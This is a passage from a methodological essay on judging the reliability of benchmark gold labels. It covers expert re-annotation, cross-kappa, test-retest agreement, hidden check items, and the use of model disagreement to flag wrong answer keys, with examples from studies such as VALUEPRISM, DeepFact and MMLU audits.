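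Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, met some of these conditions. They audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. The benchmark's builders had used GPT-4 to extract the patient details needed to calculate the gold answers. Ye and colleagues had a newer model recompute the answers without seeing the originals. Physicians then worked out 50 of the answers, mostly from scratch and without seeing either version. The original answers matched the physicians' on 20% of these items, and the recomputed answers matched on 74%.

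The 20% figure is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole, because the team chose the 50 items from a list ranked by how far the original and recomputed answers differed. For the full test set, the team estimates that at least 27% of the labels are wrong or impossible to compute. Only one physician saw each item, so nobody knows how often two physicians would have agreed. The evidence against the original labels is still strong, since two independent calculations rarely arrive at the same wrong number. Disagreements between the physician and the newer model are harder to explain, because either answer could be wrong or the patient's note could support both.

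### A simple model for yes/no items

Suppose that every item has a right answer, that each expert finds it with probability r, and that the experts' errors are independent. If the gold labels are always correct, an expert matches gold whenever the expert is right, which happens at rate r. Two experts match each other if both are right or both are wrong:

r² + (1 − r)²

With r = 0.9, experts match the gold labels 90% of the time but match each other only 82% of the time, because comparing two experts involves two fallible labels instead of the one involved in a comparison with gold.

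Real gold labels also contain mistakes. If a gold label is right with probability g, experts match it at rate

rg + (1 − r)(1 − g)

If gold is one more label of the same quality, g = 0.9, and experts match it at a rate of 0.82, the same rate at which they match each other. If gold is right only 70% of the time, experts match it at a rate of 0.66 but still match each other at 0.82. If gold is the majority vote of five equally good annotators, it is right about 99% of the time, and experts match it at a rate of 0.89, almost as often as if it were always right.

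When two experts label each item, both, one or neither may match the gold label. Their average agreement with gold is the share of items where both match it plus half the share where only one does. Their agreement with each other is the share where both match it plus the share where neither does. The table shows both figures for five situations.

| Situation | Both match gold | Split | Both reject gold | Experts with gold | Experts with each other |
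|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are right 90% of the time, gold always | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Experts and gold are each right 90% of the time | 73% | 18% | 9% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Experts are right 90% of the time, gold 70% | 57% | 18% | 25% | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| No item has a single right answer, but 90% of experts favour the gold label on each | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| All experts accept gold on 64% of items and divide evenly on the other 36% | 73% | 18% | 9% | 0.82 | 0.82 |

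The fourth row is indistinguishable from the first. If a share p of experts favours the gold label on an indeterminate item, experts match gold at rate p and each other at p² + (1 − p)², the same formula as in the first row but with a different letter. The dissenting tenth of answers are errors in the first row and defensible judgments in the fourth. Adding experts does not help tell the rows apart, because in both cases each new expert has a 90% chance of choosing the gold label.

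More experts per item would help to distinguish the second row from the fifth. With ten, the second row would produce mostly lopsided votes, such as nine to one, while the fifth would produce a mix of unanimous and roughly even votes. An even vote could still come from a very hard item with one right answer. Ruling that out would take a different kind of evidence, such as whether the same expert gives the same answer a month later.

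Small samples also make the comparison less precise. The gap between the two rates in the first row is 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points for two experts and 100 items, so the gap could easily fail to show up in a sample of 30 items.

### What the combinations of rates can mean

When experts agree with each other but not with the gold labels, that is the clearest evidence that something is wrong with the gold labels. Part of this inference requires no assumptions about which answers are right or whether errors are independent. On any item, the chance that two randomly chosen experts match cannot be higher than the share who chose the most popular label. If the gold label were the most popular one on every item, experts would match gold at least as often as they match each other. If they match each other more often, and sampling error cannot explain the difference,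 then on some items another label must be more popular among experts than the gold one.

The label most experts choose may still be wrong, since they may share a misconception or understand the construct differently from the benchmark's builders. Looking at the items where experts reject the gold label usually helps explain the disagreement. If the experts can point to a misread sentence or a miscalculation, the gold label is probably an error. If they appeal to a principle missing from the guidelines, the two groups have answered different questions.

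**Experts agree neither with each other nor with the gold labels.** When experts agree with the gold labels about as rarely as they agree with each other, a gold label counts as one more expert's opinion. Hard items, vague guidelines and questions without a single answer could all produce this result. The experts' labels shouldn't be treated as the corrected gold, because a different pair of experts would have supplied different corrections.

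**Experts agree with gold more than with each other.** This is expected when the gold label is better than a single expert's label, either because it is correct or because it summarises many opinions. It can also happen if the experts have seen the gold labels or helped to write them.

The pattern is similar when the comparison label comes from a model. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) compared AI judges with a panel of experts. Kappa averaged 0.59 between an expert and the judge Sonnet 5, but only 0.48 between two experts. The paper attributes this partly to disagreement among the experts and describes the result as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". This cautious reading is sensible, since the experts' alphas on the two questions they answered were only 0.53 and 0.49.

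### Putting both comparisons on one scale

Raw match rates depend on how common each label is, so a team also needs a chance-corrected way to compare experts with gold. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, developed one for any two pools of annotators who label the same items. The method, abbreviated xRR, extends Cohen's kappa to pairs that contain one label from each pool:

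κₓ = 1 − dₒ / dₑ

Here dₒ is the average disagreement over all such pairs within items, and dₑ is the average when the two labels may come from different items. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, from The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, gives a small example in which two groups of two people give yes/no labels to four items. The labels differ in 4 of the 16 cross-group pairs within items (dₒ = 0.25) and in 28 of the 64 pairs across all items (dₑ = 0.4375), so cross-kappa is 1 − 0.25/0.4375, or about 0.43.

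Disagreement inside either pool limits how well the pools can agree with each other. Wong and colleagues express this approximately as

κₓ ≈ ρ × √(reliability of X) × √(reliability of Y)

where ρ is the correlation that the pools' average labels would have without random error. Dividing cross-kappa by the two square roots gives normalized cross-kappa, an estimate of ρ.

The formula gives the same results as the yes/no model above. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and r = 0.9, the experts' kappa with each other is 0.64. A perfect gold label has reliability 1, so cross-kappa is √0.64 × 1, or 0.80. If gold is one more label of the same quality, cross-kappa is √0.64 × √0.64, or 0.64. Normalized cross-kappa is 1 in both cases, because normalization removes random error and leaves only systematic differences between the pools. It is therefore useful for testing whether two groups have the same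 concept in mind, but it is the wrong figure for judging stored gold labels. A benchmark scores systems against its labels with their random errors included, so plain cross-kappa matters more. Normalizing also requires the reliability of the gold labels, which nobody can calculate if the benchmark's builders kept only one label per item and discarded the votes.

Wong and colleagues applied the method to four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, collected separately in three cities. The videos and the form were the same in all three cities.

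| Emotion | Pools | Kappa within each pool | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For sadness, two raters from different cities agreed nearly as well as two from the same city. For awe, the low cross-kappa mostly reflects disagreement within each city. For contentment, each pool applied the label fairly consistently, but one city's labels did not help predict the other's. If one pool had supplied the gold labels and the other had re-annotated the same items, the re-annotators would have agreed with each other but not with the gold labels, and they might have reported that the benchmark was full of errors. The figures give no reason to prefer either city's reading of contentment.

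The blog post treats cross-kappa as a measure of validity when one pool consists of experts. That is reasonable if the experts' judgment is the best available evidence about the construct, as when radiologists look for tumours. In other cases, cross-kappa measures conformity to the experts. The post notes that experts may disagree because nobody has defined the construct clearly, for example when they are asked whether a photograph of a Lego figure holding a Lego guitar contains a guitar.

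### Physicians re-tag a benchmark they helped to build

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, report a nearly complete version of the two-comparison design. Their benchmark, VALUEPRISM, contains 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. Each option has four tags, which record whether it promotes, violates or is neutral toward each of four values in medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In one psychiatric emergency, for example, holding the patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. The researchers use the 400 tags as gold labels to infer which values a model or a physician puts first.

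The language model GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and their tags. One physician could then edit, approve or reject each case, and another approved or rejected the result. Later, eight physicians re-tagged all 50 cases between them, without seeing the original tags or each other's answers. Forty-three cases received two sets of new tags and seven received three.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Physicians with each other, raw agreement | 59.0% |
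| Physicians with each other, ordinal alpha | 0.527 |
| Physicians with the original tags, raw agreement | 70% |
| Ordinal alpha with the original tags added as another rater | 0.620 |

The physicians agreed with the original tags more than with each other, so the original tags were closer to the centre of physicians' opinion than a typical physician's tags were. The rise in alpha understates the difference, because the 0.620 covers pairs of physicians as well as pairs that include an original tag. If the expected disagreement stayed about the same, the alpha between physicians and the original tags was roughly 0.67. Under the xRR formula, that alpha would have been about 0.53 for tags of the same quality as one physician's, and at most about 0.73 for perfectly reliable tags.

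All eight physicians had helped to construct or approve the benchmark, so this is weaker evidence for the tags than it would be if they had been newcomers. Some may have remembered cases, and all had worked with the ideas behind the tags. An outside group might have matched the tags less often, so the 70% is probably a high estimate.

Of the disagreements between physicians, 83% were between "neutral" and one of the other two tags, and 17% were between "promotes" and "violates". Physicians mostly agreed about the direction of an effect and differed over whether it was big enough to count. The definitions set no threshold for this. An option is neutral if it "does not meaningfully engage" the value, but how much counts as "meaningfully" is not stated. The builders may have added to the problem by not allowing both options in a case to promote the same value, or both to violate it, because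 such a pair would not help to distinguish people's priorities. If both options promote the patient's interests, at least one must still have "neutral" or "violates" as its original tag, while a physician who judges each option on its merits would mark both as "promotes".

Overall rates also don't show how the physicians treated individual tags. A majority chose the original tag for 220 of the 400 and a different tag for 38. There was no majority for the other 142. The 38 are the obvious candidates for label errors, though most cases had two physicians, so a majority usually means two people agreed.

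Chandak and colleagues then replaced the 38 tags, kept the other 362, and recalculated the value profiles of 12 language models from the same decisions. The top-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values for only 2. The ranking of models by distance from physicians changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.788. So the tags seem adequate for judging which models most resemble the physician panel, but too uncertain to show that a given model puts autonomy first.

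The researchers also asked a separate panel of 25 physicians which option they would recommend in each case. Fleiss' kappa was 0.244, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. This kappa is well below the alpha of 0.527 for the tags, although the alpha is somewhat higher than a nominal coefficient would be because it uses ordinal distance. The low kappa fits the benchmark's design, because its builders wanted dilemmas on which reasonable physicians differ and set no gold answer for the recommendation. But they did need physicians to agree on the tags, because the method treats the tags as a fixed description of what each option sacrifices. One of their drafting criteria was that the ethical conflict should not "invite subjective interpretation". The tag alpha, which came from people who had worked on the benchmark, suggests that many cases don't meet this criterion.

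### The original annotator as one more coder

VALUEPRISM's re-annotators were insiders, but in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) re-annotated texts that other people had labelled. They drew 100 texts at random from each of 14 political science studies that had sorted texts into two categories, and labelled them independently, without training or discussion. Most of the original coding instructions were unpublished, so they reconstructed codebooks from the articles with a language model's help. Their alphas ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric.

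Three of the studies had original human labels for the same yes/no concept. For each text, Nakamura and colleagues calculated how often the original label disagreed with their three labels and subtracted how often their three labels disagreed with each other. None of the differences was clearly positive, which would have meant that the original annotator disagreed with the new coders more than they disagreed with each other. The difference was close to zero for negative campaigning and gun control. It was negative for whether US officials discussed an adversary's domestic politics, so the new coders agreed with the original labels more than with each other on that concept.

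The level of agreement also matters, because the difference can be zero even when the labels are very different. The new coders matched each other on 98.7% of the texts about negative campaigning but on only 72% of those about gun control. In the yes/no model, if all the labels are equally good and errors are independent, 72% agreement implies that about one label in six is wrong, among the published labels as well as the new ones. If some of the texts have no single right answer, there is no such error rate to estimate. Nakamura and colleagues likewise note that when a model's answer differs from a reference label, the comparison cannot show whether the model is wrong, the label is wrong, or the text and codebook allow both readings.

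For the third concept, the team rewrote its codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then labelled the same texts again. Alpha among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and the difference from the original labels moved to about zero. Vague instructions had apparently made the new coders noisier than the original annotator. Familiarity may also have contributed to the improvement, since the coders wrote the new rules themselves and had already read the texts.

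The team checked its labels against specialists in two further studies, on climate security and fiscal policy. Five political scientists each labelled 20 texts from the study in their field. Half were the texts on which 13 language models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least. The specialists matched each other 93% of the time on the high-agreement texts and 60% on the low-agreement texts. They matched the non-specialist coders almost as often, at 90% and 56%. Specialists therefore also disagreed on the contested texts, although 20 texts per study is a small sample deliberately chosen from the extremes.

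Nakamura and colleagues conclude from these results, and from a larger comparison with the 13 models, that human labels should not automatically take precedence. All but the oldest model agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. This is good evidence that the published labels are prone to error on the same texts as everyone else's. The evidence that the labels are equally good is weaker, because 100 texts may be too few to reveal a modest difference, and reconstructed codebooks probably lowered agreement among the new coders.

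### Why experts should not see the gold label

Showing experts the gold label and asking whether it is right takes less work than having them label from scratch. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) found that the two procedures can give very different results for entity linking, the task of finding names in a text and linking each one to the matching Wikipedia entry. Standard scoring requires an exact match with the gold label, so a system that marks only "Lincoln" gets no credit if the gold label covers "President Lincoln".

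Ding and colleagues showed crowd workers gold labels from eight datasets, along with labels from two AI models. Workers could accept a label, change its link or remove it. The models had scored poorly under exact matching, but workers accepted nearly all of their labels, often at a higher rate than the gold labels. When three workers checked a label that both models and the gold standard shared, two or more declined it in under 5% of cases. In an earlier project in which people labelled from scratch, all three annotators agreed on only 16% of the labels. That project used other texts, so the change of procedure does not explain the whole gap.

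People are likely to accept a label more often when they see it first, for two reasons. Several labels may be good enough, so a worker can honestly accept one they would never have written. People also tend to accept whatever option they are given, which psychologists call the default effect. Either could produce a high acceptance rate, but only the first has anything to do with the label. Checking displayed labels also misses omissions. Workers accepted 96.4% of the gold labels in the ACE2004 dataset, yet the dataset lacked nearly 65% of the links that workers had accepted from any source.

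*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) later isolated the effect of the display by asking 410 crowd workers to mark themes in quotes from community conversations. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels proposed by a language model, either as text or already highlighted on the form. Workers readily adopted the suggestions, so their mix of labels differed significantly from that of workers who saw none. Those who saw suggestions were no faster but mostly felt more confident. Language models scored significantly higher when the assisted labels were used as gold.

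When annotators accept displayed gold labels without thinking, they undermine the two-comparison design more than ordinary noise does, because their agreement rates can match those of careful experts. Suppose annotators each accept 80% of the displayed labels without thinking and toss a coin for the rest. They will match gold 90% of the time and each other 82% of the time, the same rates as careful experts who are right on nine items out of ten.

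Showing annotators a rival label next to the gold one stops the gold label from being the default, but their verdicts may still be unreliable. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues searched well-known benchmarks for label errors by showing five crowd workers the gold label and a model's alternative, then taking the majority verdict. In *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022) repeated the procedure on nine of the benchmarks and compared the two sets of majority verdicts. Alpha was about 0.07 on the three text benchmarks and between 0.38 and 0.58 on the six image benchmarks. An algorithm had selected the items as likely errors, so these figures describe the most doubtful labels. Alpha was higher on all nine benchmarks with more qualified workers, and on Amazon reviews it rose from 0.07 to 0.64. A panel's majority verdict against a gold label is therefore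 weak evidence that the label is wrong until a second panel reaches the same verdict.

VALUEPRISM offers a rough comparison of the two procedures on the same material. Physicians who reviewed displayed tags changed at least one tag in 36% of the final cases. Physicians who tagged the cases blind disagreed with 30% of the finished tags. With eight tags per case, that rate would put at least one difference in about 94% of cases if the differences were spread at random. The differences surely cluster to some extent, but physicians who tag blind still seem to depart from the benchmark in many cases that a reviewer would have left unchanged.

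## When does low agreement come from error or difficulty?

Agreement can be low on a well-posed question because some annotators miss the right answers. They may make careless mistakes, lack some knowledge, or run out of time on an item that takes hours to settle. More attention, knowledge or evidence should then bring the labels together, and researchers can test this by supplying them and measuring agreement again.

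| Test | Result that suggests careless work | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden items with known answers | Annotators fail easy hidden items | They pass the hidden items but still disagree on the others |
| Relabelling after a delay | Annotators contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other | Each annotator repeats the same label |
| More time or evidence | A slower second reading is enough to bring the labels together | The labels converge only when new evidence arrives, or never |
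| Training | Annotators who know the rules still break them at random | Mistakes of one kind disappear once someone explains the rule |
| Discussion | One side points to something it overlooked | Both sides have seen everything and keep their labels |

### Experts who failed hidden checks

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid items with known answers in the work of PhD students who were checking AI-written research reports. The students had all published as first authors in the fields they checked, which ranged from control theory to public health. They wrote the research questions themselves and chose the reports they felt most confident about. They then decided whether the scientific literature supported each selected sentence.

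A quarter of the sentences were hidden checks. For most of these, the researchers had planted an error in a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The others were narrow claims that their cited source clearly supported.

The experts judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Of these claims, 120 contained planted errors, so marking every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The experts must have caught between 64 and 87 of the errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they recognised.

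Carelessness is a poor explanation for the failures, because the experts knew about the hidden checks and had to pass them to receive full pay. The task was very demanding, since one claim can take hours to verify and one report can contain hundreds of claims. In a pilot study, the annotators' attention faded over long sessions. The failures don't seem to be differences of opinion either. When the experts later saw the hidden claims and learned how the researchers had made them, they accepted the intended verdict on 99.3%.

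Annotators can fail a hidden check item because they were inattentive or because the item was difficult, so separating the two causes requires some checks that any attentive annotator would get right. If annotators pass the checks and still disagree on the other items, carelessness is an unlikely cause. But researchers can only build checks from items whose answers they already know, so the checks cannot establish that the other items have a correct answer.

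### What happened when the experts got more evidence

Huang and colleagues then asked the experts to audit their labels. An AI agent checked the same claims and submitted its own verdict, with reasons, wherever it disagreed with the current label. The expert compared the two sets of reasons and changed the label only if the agent's were better. The experts did not know how good each agent was, and the researchers warned them that both the agent's verdicts and their own earlier labels contained mistakes.

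| Round | Agent that challenged the labels | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The experts judged the agent's answers rather than just copying them. In the first audit, the agent was right about roughly 73% of the hidden claims, and experts who audited it did better than either the experts or the agent had done alone. Experts changed their label in four out of five cases where they had been wrong and the agent was right, but they also switched to the agent's wrong label in about one out of six cases where they had been right.

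On another 11.2% of the hidden claims, the expert and the agent were both wrong, and none of these labels improved. An audit begins only when the agent disagrees with the label, so a shared mistake does not trigger one. This result therefore does not show that a second reading is useless.

The rise in accuracy suggests that the experts had often lacked evidence. However, besides the agent's documents and arguments, the audits gave them more time and a second look at the claims. A comparison group that reread the claims without an agent would show how much the evidence contributed.

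### Asking the same person twice

Test-retest agreement is how often an annotator gives an item the same label on a second occasion. It is useful because random slips affect it in the same way they affect agreement between annotators.

Suppose that all annotators understand a set of yes/no items in the same way, but each label has a 10% chance of being a slip. Two labels for the same item then match 82% of the time, whether they come from two people or from one person on two days. Now suppose that nobody slips, but any two annotators understand 18% of the items differently, and each keeps the same reading over time. Two annotators still match 82% of the time, but each always matches their own earlier labels. If both problems are present, annotators match their own earlier labels 82% of the time and each other's labels about 70% of the time.

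Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express the same idea as a sum. The error in annotator i's label for item j on occasion t is

εᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where βⱼ comes from the item, ρᵢ from the annotator's stable tendencies and σᵢⱼₜ from the circumstances of the moment, such as tiredness. In one of their examples, an annotator calls "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on the next. That is momentary error, and it lowers both kinds of agreement. In another, one annotator twice accepts a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, while a second annotator without the medical knowledge twice rejects it. That lowers only the agreement between them. If an item pushes everyone towards the same wrong label every time, neither kind of agreement falls, and the error is invisible to both measures.

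Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, combine the two measures in a grid with four cases:

| | Annotators mostly disagree with each other | Annotators mostly agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **They repeat their own labels** | Different perspectives on a subjective task | Straightforward items and good labels |
| **They change their own labels** | Ambiguous or difficult items, or poor work | Systematic errors, or values that changed over time |

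The bottom-right case should be rare because, on average, people agree with themselves at least as often as with each other, unless something changes between sessions. Suppose two annotators independently say "yes" to an item with fixed probabilities p and q. They both say "yes" with probability pq, which is never more than the average of p² and q², the probabilities that each says "yes" in two sessions. The same holds for "no".

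Abercrombie and colleagues tried out the grid on 50 items from each of four language datasets. They had crowd workers label the items twice, two weeks apart, and sixteen people completed every round.

| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
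| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The annotators contradicted their own earlier labels about 26% of the time and each other about 33% of the time. Random inconsistency alone would make the two figures equal, so it could account for most of the disagreement between annotators. The gap is widest when they judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task researchers usually consider objective, and much narrower when they judge offensiveness. The 26% is not an estimate for ordinary items, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

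Their attempt to validate the grid failed. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not predict where the items fell in the grid. The researchers also disagreed heavily with each other, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The grid may not work, or the categories may have been too unreliable to test it.

Memory can inflate test-retest consistency, because people may remember their first label and repeat it. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which consistency fell as the time between labeling rounds grew, one with gaps of a week to a month and the other with gaps of minutes to days. If memory raises self-agreement, stable differences between people will look larger than they are. Huang and colleagues' experts repeated 92.7% of their labels after about a month, but the agents' verdicts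 were on the screen both times, so this figure probably overstates how stable the experts' own judgments were.

Annotators can also make the same mistake consistently. The annotator who twice rejected the vitamin D claim fits the "different perspectives" case by the numbers, but lacked a fact. The same goes for someone who misreads the guidelines in the same way every time. Even a careful annotator can be inconsistent if two labels are equally defensible, and might choose one in March and the other in April.

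### What training can and cannot reveal

Training should reduce disagreement that comes from missing knowledge or misunderstood rules, so if disagreement stays the same after good training, inexperience is a less likely cause. Apparent improvement is harder to interpret. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, asked crowd workers whether one text was factually consistent with another, and those who labelled more items were more accurate. They may have learned from practice, or the workers who were good at the task may have stayed while others left. Comparing the same workers' early and late labels would help distinguish these explanations.

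The researchers also asked the workers to explain each answer, which helped reveal careless work. They rejected 49.2% of the submissions, mostly because the explanation was meaningless, contradicted the label or had obviously been copied. Agreement on the accepted labels was still close to chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.074. Of the texts that three workers unanimously called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original label and the researchers' corrected label.

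*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* examines the mistakes of trained annotators. Twenty-four students spent a semester learning to label evaluative language in TED talks. They decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling, judged a person or assessed a thing. A senior linguist's labels for 440 of the sentences served as the gold standard. The students' alphas for the three categories ranged from −0.04 to 0.54 across subject areas.

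Some of the students' disagreements look like slips. One student marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as not evaluative, despite the word "badly". Others arose because one student had not followed a rule. The guidelines covered only the speaker's own emotions, so a sentence about people who didn't like the music should not have counted as a feeling. In other cases, the guidelines gave too little help. One long sentence contained "furious" in its first half and "absolutely" in its second, and each student labelled only one half. The paper suggests splitting such sentences into clauses. More care would not have prevented that last kind of disagreement, because the instructions left the students free to focus on different things.

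The paper often blames tiredness or limited English, but these explanations came after the fact. Having the same students relabel the same sentences after a rest would test whether tiredness was the cause. The study also had no untrained group for comparison, so nobody knows how much the semester of training helped.

For talks about entertainment, the students agreed fairly well with each other on which sentences were evaluative, but when the senior linguist's labels were included, agreement was among the lowest of all subject areas. The students may have shared a misconception, which comparing their labels only with each other could not reveal. But only two students labelled each talk and only one senior linguist set the standard, so the senior linguist could be the outlier. Labels from a second senior linguist, working independently, would make it much clearer who was mistaken.

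### Discussion that uncovers a mistake

Discussion can show why two people disagreed, as long as they label independently first. Nahum and colleagues had several language models label samples from four datasets about factual consistency, then looked for items where the models contradicted the original label. Two of the researchers relabelled 222 items in random order, without seeing the original labels or the models' answers. They then discussed the items they disagreed on.

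After discussion, the annotators' raw agreement rose from 75.7% to 93.2%, and Fleiss' kappa from 0.486 to 0.851. The number of items they disagreed on fell from 54 to 15. Of the 39 changes, 27 went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one annotator had found a contradiction that the other had missed. We would expect this imbalance from oversights, because a contradiction is easy to miss but can be checked once someone points it out. Nahum and colleagues think the few unresolved items may reflect real label variation instead of clear errors.

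Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels in the four samples were wrong, judging by the corrected labels. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers kept the original label whenever the models agreed with it. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different answer, over two thirds of the original labels were wrong.

Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it, because one person may defer to the other. In Huang and colleagues' pilot study, second annotators from a slightly different specialty often adopted the main annotator's view, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. A changed label is good evidence of an error only if the person who changed it can name what went wrong, such as an overlooked sentence or a misapplied rule. A team should record the reason for each change and allow people to leave an item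 unresolved.

Huang and colleagues used a more structured procedure to check 29 cases where their AI agent disagreed with the labels in SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims whose labels come with evidence from paper abstracts. Experts first checked whether the evidence supported the benchmark's label. If it did, they compared the benchmark's explanation with the agent's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-supported one. Hiding the source makes it harder for experts to defer to the benchmark's reputation.

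The procedure revealed some labels that were wrong from the start and others that had become outdated. SciFact marked as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, but its evidence only showed no convincing link for *common* variants of the gene. According to another label, ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events. The original annotator was right to conclude this from the evidence in the benchmark, but newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. After the review, the agent's estimated accuracy on SciFact rose from 84.6% to 94.7%, which means that the experts attributed about 19 of the 29 disagreements to faults in the benchmark.

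Reviewing every disagreement takes a lot of work, and Huang and colleagues measured how reviewing fewer affects accuracy. If experts had reviewed only a random quarter of the disagreements in each round, accuracy on the hidden claims would have reached 76.2% after three rounds, compared with 90.9% when they reviewed all of them. With three quarters, it would have reached 89.5%. Requiring a second, automated auditor to approve each change made little difference. It blocked some bad revisions in one round and some good ones in the next.

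### When models unanimously reject the answer key

Experts' time is scarce, so researchers increasingly use models to choose the labels that people should check. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 5,406 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the benchmark's key.

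The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a different answer from both the models and the key. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), had already covered 34 of the disputed questions, and Yue and Vance identified the other 29 errors themselves. In one question, the answer marked correct was that importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would lower both US net exports and GDP. The models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same, which is correct because the import adds as much to domestic spending as it subtracts from net exports.

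These were clearly label errors, and disagreement among annotators isn't needed to explain them. But checking only for keys that every model's answer contradicts is a poor way to find all the errors. Of 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, the models' answers all differed from the key in the same way for only 34, so this method would have missed the other 51 (60%).

Agreement among models is also less reliable on harder questions, because models make similar mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models both missed a question about an image, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have done so 26–27% of the time. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions for which all eight candidate answers agreed. On three common benchmarks, 13–22% of these unanimous answers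 were wrong according to the key, and on a benchmark written for experts, 79% were. Some of the keys may be wrong, but probably not enough of them to explain the 79%.

Unanimous disagreement with a label is a good reason for an expert to check the item, though the expert may find a fault other than a wrong label. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspicious questions from GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Only one had independent evidence that its label was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

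When models disagree on a question, ambiguity may be a more likely fault than a wrong answer key. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review 445 medical questions on which four leading models gave different answers. Claude answered each question before judging the key, and did not see the other models' answers. After a second check, 60 questions remained flagged. Of these, 39 were ambiguous or flawed, 15 had an equally defensible alternative answer, four had a wrong key and two had an outdated one. Clinicians have yet to check these judgments. Most of the 445 questions were not flagged, so models often disagree just because a question is hard.

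A high failure rate alone does not show whether an item is hard or mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs that two groups of annotators have since relabelled independently. According to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of all validation images had a wrong label, compared with 61% of the images that all 66 image classifiers got wrong. Another 26% of these images had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could have named a different one. Only 11% showed a single object and were correctly labelled. Someone who builds a harder benchmark from the items that every model fails may therefore collect mostly label errors.

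### Estimating each annotator's error rate

Sometimes nobody can relabel the items, and the only evidence is a table of who gave which label. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for such cases in 1979. It estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together, without gold labels.

Each annotator has a confusion matrix, which records how likely they are to give each label when a particular label is the true one. For example, it might show that someone calls 30% of harmful replies harmless but almost never makes the opposite mistake. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for viewers' engagement, describes how the estimation works:

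1. Estimate the most likely true label for each item from all its annotators' labels.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these estimates to calculate their error rates.
3. Estimate the true labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the last two steps until a stopping rule is met, for example after a fixed number of rounds.

The third step uses the formula

P(true label is k) ∝ πₖ × ∏ₘ θₘ(k, zₘ)

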